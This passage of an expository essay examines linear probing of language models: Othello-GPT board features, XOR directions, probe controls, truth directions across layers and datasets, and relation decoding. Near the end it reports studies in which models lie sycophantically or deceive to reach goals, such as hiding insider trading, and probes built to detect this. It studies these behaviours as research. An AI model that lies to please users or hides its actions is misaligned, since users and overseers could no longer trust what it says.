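The derivation also explains the 75%. Li and colleagues report that always answering "empty" is wrong for 52.95% of tiles, so about 47% are empty. Empty tiles are easy to identify because, apart from the four filled at the start of the game, a tile is occupied exactly when its move appears in the input. A probe that recognises every empty tile and guesses the colour of the rest at random would score 47% plus half of 53%, or 73.5%. The linear colour probe in the 2023 paper scored 75.0%, and the one on a network with random weights scored 73.3%. The 75% could therefore come almost entirely from recognising empty tiles and guessing the other tiles' colours. The small excess over 73.5% may arise because the player who has just moved tends to own more discs, which makes the turn a weak clue to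 colour.

### Was it fair to relabel the feature?

Replacing colour with ownership led to further tests that the new definition could have failed. Probes for the two players' turns might have found unrelated directions, or adding the "mine" direction to an activation might have left the network's moves unchanged. Without such tests, a redefinition like this could protect the hypothesis from any counterexample. The original claim, that colour is linearly decodable over all positions, remains false at any tolerance below about 20%.

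According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg expected a non-linear one. Olah was right, and because he made the prediction in advance, it counts for more than an explanation after the fact. But it would have been hard to refute because, as Nanda reports it, the prediction did not name the linear features. If ownership had failed too, someone could have kept looking for others.

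Nanda and colleagues use an example from physics to show that whether a representation is linear depends on the choice of feature. Suppose a network that computes gravitational force has a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly and squared distance linearly. Newton's law uses the square, so the second description arguably fits the computation better, but the activations are the same under both.

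### Features that no one would expect a model to need

A network could store o × p along a third direction, which would make colour linearly decodable as well. Othello-GPT doesn't do this, but some language models seem to, even for combinations with no apparent use.

An informal experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, used 3,000 true and false statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A linear probe used the layer 14 activation at the final full stop to predict whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. After training on 80% of the statements, it classified the rest almost perfectly. The result was similar for random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

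The baseline for the XOR probe is 75% rather than chance. The rule "Alice" OR "not" already agrees with the XOR in three of the four cases, so a linear probe can reach 75% without any extra direction. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still decode the two original features, but the XOR probe didn't exceed 75%, so training must have contributed something. In a provisional attempt to repeat the result on another model, with product reviews, the XOR probe peaked at 75%. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it passed 75% only in the last layer.

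One possible explanation is that XORs are useful to the model. If an activation contains a, b and their product, a linear function can compute any of the 16 yes-or-no functions of a and b, so later layers can use any of them. But a model has no obvious use for the XOR of "true" and "banana", so this explanation requires the model to compute XORs more or less indiscriminately.

The other explanation is that XORs are a by-product. I find this more natural to state for a concrete mechanism than for models in general.

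For instance, some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens) may help write both features and contribute less to each when both are present. The vector for "Alice" would then differ slightly in negated sentences, and in thousands of dimensions a probe can detect a small but consistent difference.

A toy network shows how such a by-product can arise. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair among 100 on-off inputs, of which three were on at a time. In the trained network, each neuron gives each input either a small positive weight or a larger negative one, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, and the right weighted sum of the groups' responses gives the AND. Newgas points out that other weighted sums give any other truth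 table, so the XOR is linearly decodable even though the network was trained only to compute ANDs.

The XOR is harder to read than the inputs. In Newgas's simplified example, which ignores interference from other inputs, solving for the weights on the four groups gives values up to 13.3 for the XOR but no higher than 4 for a single input. A probe with a penalty on large weights would therefore favour the single input. The XOR was also weaker in LLaMA-2-13B. The two original features were visible along the first and third principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards. Both explanations predict this difference, so it can't be used to choose between them.

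Some combinations of features may have no exact linear readout. Thirteen on-off features have 8,192 possible products, counting the constant and the features themselves, and these products are linearly independent if all combinations of values occur. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so with the constant they supply at most 5,121 independent linear functions, which is too few to represent every product exactly.

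Even so, the pairs that do work weaken the usual inference from a successful probe. "Exactly one of Alice and not" satisfies the formation clause of Definition 4, although hardly anyone would call it a concept the model has. A probe that succeeds on a more plausible label, such as "true statement", may likewise be detecting a combination of simpler properties that happens to match the label in that dataset.

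XOR directions can also make a probe fail on new inputs. Suppose an activation contains a along one direction and s × a × b along another, and b is 1 throughout the training data. The second direction then contains a copy of a, scaled by s, and a probe that weights each direction by its strength gives the score a(1 + s²). On inputs where b is −1, the score becomes a(1 − s²). If the two directions are equally strong (s = 1), this score is zero and the probe can't detect a. If s is 0.3, the score falls only from 1.09a to 0.91a, and the probe still works.

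### Controls for what the probe itself contributes

Long before these experiments, researchers worried that a probe might compute a feature instead of finding it in the model. Nanda notes that, in an extreme case, a powerful network attached to Othello-GPT as a "probe" could extract the list of moves and compute the board from scratch. Lee and colleagues review the methods developed in response to this worry.

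In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, which typically give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity suggests that the probe's success depends on the activations and not just on its own capacity to memorise.

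Low selectivity is harder to interpret, even for a linear probe. If a control task has 2,000 distinct words and the activations have 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can normally memorise every label, as Cover's theorem implies. Selectivity would then be close to zero no matter how well the model represents the real feature. The control task must also match the feature. For Othello-GPT, random labels for the 60 possible moves would test whether a probe can memorise labels for the latest move, which has little to do with reading the board.

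Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed another measure, minimum description length, in 2020. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and both sides retrain the probe after each batch. The better the probe predicts the next batch, the fewer bits that batch takes.

Suppose there are 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels, which take 1,000 bits to encode without a probe. If the probe does no better than chance on the first 100 labels and then gives each correct answer a probability of 95%, the total is about 167 bits. If it needs 800 labels to reach that level, the total is about 815 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the feature is much easier to learn from the first representation.

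Tiago Pimentel and colleagues examined probe complexity in two papers from the same year. One argued that a probe's accuracy means little unless its complexity is also considered. The other pointed out that a more powerful probe gives a better estimate of whether an activation contains some information at all. A linear probe answers the narrower question of whether the information is available in a linear format.

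In 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues introduced a non-linear probe that recovered grammatical structure better than linear probes did, which shows how the two answers can differ. Their probe extends an earlier one, which looked for a linear transformation of the activations that made the distance between two words match their distance in the sentence's grammatical tree. White and colleagues replaced that transformation with a kernel, a similarity measure that allows curved relations.

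Later researchers used the same comparison to argue for linearity. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared linear probes for the value of a number with two-layer probes that had 256 hidden units, and found no clear advantage for the two-layer probes. This is good evidence only if both probes are accurate. On the Othello network with random weights, the linear and non-linear probes had similar accuracies, 73.3% and 74.6%, because neither could decode the colours.

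Networks with random weights are a useful baseline because they preserve much of the input without having learned anything from it. The non-linear Othello probe had the same design on both networks, so the difference between 74.6% and 98.3% is strong evidence that the trained network did most of the computation needed to determine the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) still describes the 2022 result as a drop in error from 26.2% on a random network to 1.7% on a trained one, with both figures taken from the same layer. This evidence is not conclusive, since a random network might preserve the moves in a form that is unusually hard for the probe to use.

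A badly fitted baseline can also exaggerate what a network has learned. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a random network, which is worse than answering "empty" every time. An accuracy of 99.6% is more than 60 points above that baseline, but only about 26 points above the 73.3% in the 2022 paper.

### What a probe's success or failure shows

An activation can contain information about a feature even if no linear function can decode it. The table assumes that the researcher measured accuracy on held-out inputs and set a tolerance strict enough that giving the same answer for every input would fail.

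| Result | Is the information present? | Is it linearly decodable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe succeeds | Yes | Yes | Ownership of discs; "Alice" XOR "not" |
| Linear probe fails despite a near-optimal fit, non-linear probe succeeds | Yes | No | Colour of discs over all positions |
| Linear probe fails after a poor fit or with too little data | Unknown | Unknown | An XOR probe with too heavy a penalty on its weights |
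| Both probes fail, linear fit near-optimal | Unknown | No | Colour of discs in a network with random weights |

In the last example, the information may well be present, because the moves determine the board and a random network probably preserves most of them. A powerful enough probe might still recover the colours.

A linear probe's success also does not show where the feature came from. If the probe does equally well on a network with random weights, the feature was already easy to read from the input, as with empty tiles in Othello. If it does much better on the trained network, training made the feature easier to decode, though the XOR results suggest that this can be a by-product.

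## Comparisons across layers and models

In the Othello experiments, changing the labels made a failing linear probe nearly perfect. Moving a probe to another layer can have as large an effect with the same labels. The clearest example comes from research on whether language models represent a statement's truth as a direction.

### Truth at every layer

Most studies of truth directions had looked at one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: two Llama 3 models, with about 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Gemma 2 models, with about 2 and 9 billion. They used nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and took three of the sets from an earlier study. They trained each probe on 70% of a set, using the residual stream at the last token, which was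 always a full stop. The table shows where truth became linearly decodable in the larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and which they analyse most closely.

| Set | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle |
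| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany | Late |
| Double count over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | Late |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations (three sets) | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |

From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain facts was nearly perfect on new plain facts. But at layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, which means it ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probe worked on both sets.

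Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already described two directions that can explain such a reversal. The general truth direction points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones. In the city data, the second direction has a simple meaning:

| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
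|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | + |

The last column is positive whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The early probes are better described as detecting this match between city and country than as mainly capturing polarity, which is how Poulis and colleagues describe them. All plain facts have the same polarity, so polarity alone could not separate the true ones from the false ones. On negated facts, an AUROC near 0 for truth is an AUROC near 1 for the match, so probes that seem to fail on truth succeed on a closely related feature, as with the Othello discs.

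Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explains about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explains about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explains more. These shares roughly predict the reversal. If the two directions are at right angles and a probe trained on plain facts weights each by its strength, the probe's score for a true affirmative statement is proportional to the sum of the two shares. Its score for a true negated statement is proportional to the general share minus the polarity-sensitive share. At layer 7 this gives 0.48 for affirmative statements and −0.28 for negated ones, so the probe reverses true and false for negated statements. At layer 12 the score for negated statements is about zero, so the probe can't separate the true ones from the false ones.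 After that the score is positive.

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12. They concluded that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace, and called it universal because they found similar subspaces in other models of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, including Gemma-2-27B-Instruct. If they had chosen layer 7 or a layer well beyond 16, one of the two directions would have dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore suggest that the two dimensions reflect a transition in the model's processing. This explanation is convincing for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model for which they report the shares in detail. The transition could still be universal if the other models also pass through it at some depth. Measuring both shares at every layer of those models would show whether they do.

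The reversal leaves open whether truth can be linearly decoded at layers 4 to 10 over a mixture of plain and negated facts. The formation clause concerns whether any linear function works over the mixture, and this probe was trained on only one half of it. The general direction's 10% share at layer 7 suggests that a probe trained on both halves might do better.

### Harder statements and different instructions

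Even in the later layers, a truth probe trained on simple statements did not generalize to harder ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts over five. A probe trained on the five-city set reached 0.82, so some of the information was linearly decodable, but not along the two-city direction. Most of the drop occurred when the list grew from two cities to three. Poulis and colleagues think that the model doesn't count when there are two cities, because it can check each one separately. An arithmetic probe trained on two operations also generalized poorly, scoring below 0.65 on three.

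Poulis and colleagues conclude that task difficulty limits truth directions. They have strong evidence for poor transfer, and the limit appeared in all four models. Their evidence that truth is not linearly decodable in the hardest sets is weaker. They trained each arithmetic probe on 700 statements and each counting probe on 1,400. In 4,096 dimensions, that is too few for a poor held-out score to rule out a better linear function. They also didn't check whether the model could judge these statements itself. The wrong answers in the arithmetic sets differ from the right ones by at most 10, and a model that has not worked out the sum by the full stop has no truth value to represent there. Harder statements are also longer, and length alone could affect the probes.

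The prompt also affected the truth direction. In a second version, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction in this version was almost at right angles to the original one. Probes trained without the question often did worse on activations from prompts that included it, with sharp drops at particular layers.

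Several control experiments narrowed down why the direction moved. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" brought the direction back close to the original, so the question alone was not enough to move it far. Replacing the question with random words of the same length, but keeping "Answer:", moved the direction less than the question did.

The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Without it, a probe trained on sums with one operation had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual sets, and a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly. With the question, the two probes reached 1.0 and 0.96. A plausible explanation is that the probes detect the model's upcoming answer, since after "Answer:" the model has to prepare the same "yes" or "no" for a sum as for a fact. In the Gemma models, the question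 mainly helped transfer from counting to simple facts.

A claim in the form of Definition 4 therefore has to include the wording around the statement in its evaluation distribution. Otherwise, "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents truth linearly at layer 25" could refer to either of two nearly unrelated directions.

### The layer puzzle

Lee and colleagues point out that theory and experiment favour different layers. The proofs that training encourages linear representations concern the final layer, whose activation the model converts directly into probabilities for the next token, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. For sentiment and for making text less toxic, the effects peak in the middle layers and then decline. Probes for place and time stop improving about halfway through the model. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering for six properties, including sycophancy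 and refusal, worked best at layer 15. Several studies found non-linear representations in the last layer, where they would be least expected given the proofs.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, offer an explanation for why middle layers are generally useful. They used each layer's activations as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, such as classifying, clustering and ranking the texts. The models included transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

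Their explanation combines three properties of a layer: how far it compresses its inputs, how smoothly the activations change from token to token, and how little they change when someone introduces typing errors. To connect these properties, they use an entropy. For each principal direction of a set of activations, let pᵢ be its share of their total squared length. The entropy is then

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

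and e^S is roughly the number of directions in use. If four directions have equal shares, e^S is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. In models that predict the next token, this number changes sharply in the middle layers, which compress their inputs strongly. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers discard noise but keep most of what matters, while the last layer can become too specialised for predicting the next token.

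This may explain why middle layers contain more usable information, but it doesn't explain why that information is linear. The entropy depends only on the activations, not on the labels, so at a given layer it has the same value for every feature. A property of the layer as a whole can't explain why, in Othello-GPT, a linear probe could recover a disc's owner but not its colour at the same layer.

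Part of the puzzle may arise because the proofs and most of the experiments concern different features. The proofs are about words the model might produce next, such as "king" or "queen", while most of the experiments are about properties of the text the model has already read. After "The city of Paris is in France." the next word hardly depends on whether the statement is true, so keeping that information in the final layer would do little to improve the prediction. If this is right, a feature should stay decodable until the last layer when the next word depends on it, and become harder to decode when it doesn't. A researcher could test this by probing the same statements with and without a question after them.

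Steering may also work better in the middle layers because later layers can pass the change on to other tokens. A vector added at the last layer can change only the prediction at that token. The success of steering in the middle may therefore have little to do with how linear the representation is there. The best layer also only tends to be in the middle, since Poulis and colleagues found that the layer that best separated true from false varied by task.

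### Why some relations are linear

Even at a single layer, a model represents some features linearly and not others. The most detailed work on why this happens is about factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays.

Suppose that a model reads "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer, and let o be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear steps lie between them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map could replace all these steps for every musician:

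o ≈ βWs + b.

To find W, they calculated how each entry of o responds to a small change in each entry of s, and averaged the result over eight examples. This average underestimates how much o changes, so the number β makes the map steeper. They scored each map on faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map predicts the same first token as the full model, and on causality, the share of edits that work. An edit uses the map in reverse to calculate what to add to s so that the model predicts, say, "guitar" for Miles Davis.

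Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In 48% of the relations, the map's prediction matched the model's for most subjects. In others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, the map usually failed, even though they had kept only facts that the model got right. But a low score doesn't refute the formation clause, because W is an average of local approximations and another linear map might do better. W did beat ordinary linear regression, but the regression had only eight training examples.

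Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked to the training data to explain the difference. They used the same kind of map, with a separate β for each relation, on about 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters). Because OLMo's developers publish its training data and its weights at intermediate stages, they could count how often a subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris", had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight stages.

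A relation's average subject-object co-occurrence count correlated more strongly with causality (r = 0.82) than the frequency of the subjects or objects alone. Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality exceeds 0.9. Average causality passed 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a relation reached that count early or late in training. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

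The thresholds make the explanation easy to test. If it is right, relations that pass 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B should nearly always have high causality, including relations nobody has measured. High causality does not show that a relation has passed the threshold, because some relations became linear below it. Models can also recall facts without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%, and each star and its constellation had appeared together 21 times on average.

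Merullo and colleagues do not claim that co-occurrence causes linearity. The model also recalls frequent facts well, and causality correlated with accuracy too (r = 0.74). Separating the effects of frequency and recall would require training copies of a model on data that differ only in how often certain pairs appear together. They consider this too expensive, although a small model might be affordable. For eight relations of a different kind, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation with frequency was only 0.42. In these relations, two words appearing together is weaker evidence that the text states the fact.

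They also tried the reverse, inferring frequency from linearity. They used scores from OLMo-7B's linear maps to predict how often an object had appeared in training, and about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten. For co-occurrence, the quantity their explanation is about, predictions for OLMo from GPT-J's scores were right 68% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the average.

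### A retest on a newer model

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a weaker link with frequency in OLMo 3 7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Rohweder and colleagues scored faithfulness instead of causality and counted whole documents instead of training sequences. Both studies took their relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset but made different selections.

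Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor of faithfulness in the subject's activation. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and used the average derivatives from other countries to turn the activation for "France" into a ranking of possible next tokens. This ranking used no information about capitals. They then checked how highly it placed the model's own answer to the real question, such as "Paris". Across seven models, the correlation between the answer's typical rank and faithfulness ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo 3 7B. They conclude that a relation is linearly decodable when its answers are already prominent in the subject's representation. Frequent co-occurrence could make an answer prominent, so the two explanations are compatible.

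The predictor works poorly when there are very few or very many possible answers. A linear map can often choose the right gender for a first name from two options, even though a first name isn't known for its gender. When there are hundreds of possible answers, as with the names of people's fathers, the map almost always fails.

The analysis also shows how much a linearity score depends on the scoring rule. The relation between US presidents and their birth years at first had a perfect faithfulness of 1.000, but only because OLMo 3 treats the space before a year as a separate token, and the map and the model both produced that space. After a correction, faithfulness fell to 0.74. If this relation and a similar one had been left uncorrected, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could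 often agree with the model without identifying any university. In Qwen3 8B, adding one line break before the neutral prompt raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66, because the activation at the first position in a text is abnormally large.

### Hierarchies in the intermediate layers

Linear maps can also recover relations with several levels, such as Japan belonging to Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia to Asia. Previous work on such hierarchies had examined only single-token words and only the vectors a model uses to produce its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied names of any length in the intermediate layers of four models, including names of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

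They estimated a separate map for each level and subject area, again from average derivatives. They applied each map in reverse to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". The predicted parent of "Osaka" is the one whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation for "Osaka". They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

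Accuracy is the share of parents predicted correctly. Causality here is the share of cases in which subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new parent's direction makes the model favour the new parent. The table averages the results over the five areas, on examples shared by all four models.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 |
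| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Accuracy is similar in all four models, but causality in the largest, Qwen3 14B, is about half that in the smallest. For organisms, it falls from 0.65 to 0.12. A feature can therefore be about equally easy to decode in two models even when editing it affects them very differently. The strength or location of the edit may have suited Qwen3 14B less well, so the lower causality doesn't show that the model uses its hierarchies less.

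The averages also hide large differences between areas. In every model, causality for research topics was below 0.2, while accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Sakata and colleagues report that a subspace of 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,000 to 5,000, is enough to hold the information about hierarchy. The subspace differs between areas, but the arrangement within it is similar.

These results support linear decodability in intermediate layers, but they don't support a claim about any particular layer. Sakata and colleagues chose settings that gave high scores, which raises the problem of selecting the best layer after the fact. They also applied each edit at every layer at once, so the causality score can't show where the model uses the hierarchy.

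### Which model sizes the evidence covers

| Study | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 2 | 2 to 9 billion |
| Bürger and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 1 and 2, Mistral | 7 to 27 billion |
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT | Tens of millions to billions |
| Hernandez and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, LLaMA | 1.5 to 13 billion |
| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo, GPT-J | 1 to 7 billion |
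| Rohweder and colleagues | OLMo 3, Qwen3, Qwen3.8 and four others | 6 to 27 billion |
| Sakata and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen3 | 3 to 14 billion |

All of these experiments require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only when the weights are published. Lee and colleagues list a few studies of larger systems, including one of truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 70B and Anthropic's work with sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. Applying the layer results to today's largest models is therefore an extrapolation, and the evidence on model size is of little help. OLMo-7B needed fewer co-occurrences than OLMo-1B to form linear relations, but Qwen3 14B did no better than Llama 3.2 3B on hierarchies.

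Poulis and colleagues also leave open whether their findings hold for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may not compute whether a sum is correct until several hundred tokens after the statement ends. A probe at the statement's full stop could then fail at every layer, even if the model later represents the answer along a direction.

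## Comparisons across datasets

A linear method can succeed on one dataset and fail on another that seems to test the same thing. This happened with word vectors long before current language models. GloVe, a 2014 method that gives every word one fixed vector, solved about 75% of the analogies ("man is to woman as king is to …") in the test its developers used, but fewer than 30% in BATS, a larger test that Anna Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. The older test relied heavily on a few relations, such as countries and their capitals, while BATS gave equal weight to 40 relations, including synonyms and word formation. The two scores may come from different sets of vectors, so the choice of relations may not explain the whole gap. But someone who had seen only the older test would have greatly overestimated how many relations correspond to a constant vector.

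A probe that separates a language model's representations of true and false statements in one dataset often fails in another. Researchers disagree about what the failure means.

### One probe for each dataset or one for all

Part of the disagreement comes from two claims that sound alike:

- **Separate probes.** For every dataset, there is a linear probe that predicts the feature within the tolerance.
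- **A shared probe.** There is a linear probe that predicts the feature within the tolerance on every dataset.

"There is a probe that works on every dataset" is a stronger claim than "for every dataset, there is a probe that works". A shared probe would also serve as the probe for each dataset, but each dataset can have its own probe even if no single probe works on all of them. Two invented networks that read comparisons of numbers illustrate the difference. Network A's activation is a single number, which is 1 if the first number in the sentence is larger than the second and −1 if it is smaller. Network B's activation has the same entry plus a second one, which is 0.2 for true statements and −0.2 for false ones.

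| Statement | True? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 is larger than 3 | Yes | 1 | (1, 0.2) |
| 3 is larger than 7 | No | −1 | (−1, −0.2) |
| 3 is smaller than 7 | Yes | −1 | (−1, 0.2) |
| 7 is smaller than 3 | No | 1 | (1, −0.2) |

In network A, the rule "true if positive" classifies every "larger" statement correctly, and "true if negative" classifies every "smaller" statement correctly. No single rule works for both, because "7 is larger than 3" and "7 is smaller than 3" have the same activation. So network A satisfies the separate-probes claim but not the shared-probe claim.

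In network B, a probe trained on the "larger" statements relies mostly on the first entry, because that entry varies most. Setting the probe's weights to the average true activation minus the average false activation gives (2, 0.4). The probe then scores "3 is smaller than 7" at −1.92 and "7 is smaller than 3" at +1.92, so the false statement scores higher than the true one. A probe with weights (0, 1) classifies all four statements correctly.

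The transfer experiment gives an AUROC of 0 in both networks, although the shared-probe claim is false in one and true in the other. A failed transfer therefore refutes only the claim that the direction this probe found also works on the second dataset. Refuting the shared-probe claim requires training on both datasets together, with enough data, and showing that even the best fit misses the tolerance. Refuting linear decodability on the second dataset requires doing the same with that dataset alone.

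Pooling the datasets into one evaluation distribution doesn't quite test the shared-probe claim either. If ten datasets have equal weight and the average error is 2%, the error on one of them could be as high as 20%. Setting an error tolerance for each dataset avoids this.

### Truth in simple statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found something close to this example in the LLaMA-2 models. They plotted the models' activations for simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, using the directions in which the activations varied most. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion model they separated along a common direction. In the 7-billion model, statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty".

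Their explanation involves two properties, much like the two directions that Bürger and colleagues later described. One property correlates with truth in both datasets, while the correlation of the second, misleading property reverses between them. The plot mainly shows whichever property varies more. For statements about cities, they suggest that the misleading property is close association, such as that between Beijing and China. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues seem to have detected much the same property.

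Training on statements together with their opposites should cancel the misleading property, since it no longer predicts truth in the combined data. This worked in the two larger models, where probes trained on both kinds of comparison correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore seems to resemble network B, with opposite directions in the separate datasets and a usable direction common to both.

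Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes merely detected plausible text. The probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities but at −0.63 for their negations, because the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where this correlation was negative. Plausibility therefore can't fully explain what the truth probes detect, although the experiments could not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

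In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to eight models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

| Models | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their chat or instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
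| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probes. The trend is clear, but the test doesn't fully support this conclusion. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even 0.51, and treats a complete reversal, with an AUROC near 0, as the same failure as chance. The choice of layer matters too. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used layer 12, near where Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-sensitive directions equally strong in the instruct version. One would expect a mixed result there, and a later layer might have given a better one.

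Another of their results shows that a linear probe trained on one dataset doesn't always get the highest score a linear probe can get on that dataset. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU probes had about 4,000 training examples (70% of the data, with 50 questions per subject and two answers per question) in 4,096 dimensions. That is too few for their low scores to show that truth is hard to decode linearly on MMLU.

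### The truthfulness spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough test of both claims. It proposes that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. The main model tested was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions.

They built datasets for five types of truth. Definitional statements are true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), and empirical ones are about the world. Logical statements follow by inference, fictional ones are true within a story ("Peter Pan can fly"), and ethical ones are judgments about an action. The ethical set has 4,000 examples, and the others have about 1,200 each.

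Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, the model first answers science and mathematics exam questions on its own, then receives each question again after a short biography of an expert who states an answer. A case counts as a lie if the model switches to the expert's answer. In the matching honest case, the expert's answer matches the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

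They also included three existing tests in which a model deceives to reach a goal, for example by hiding insider trading. The table gives the main results at layer 33.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | Held-out part of the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
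| Sycophantic lying | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single probe |

The separate-probes claim therefore holds for these datasets. The last row supports a slightly weaker version of the shared-probe claim. The same direction ranks the examples well in every dataset, but each dataset could still need its own threshold, and the formation clause of Definition 4 requires a common one.

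The failures are real, but Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among the five truth types. This somewhat favours transfer among those types over transfer to the two lying sets.

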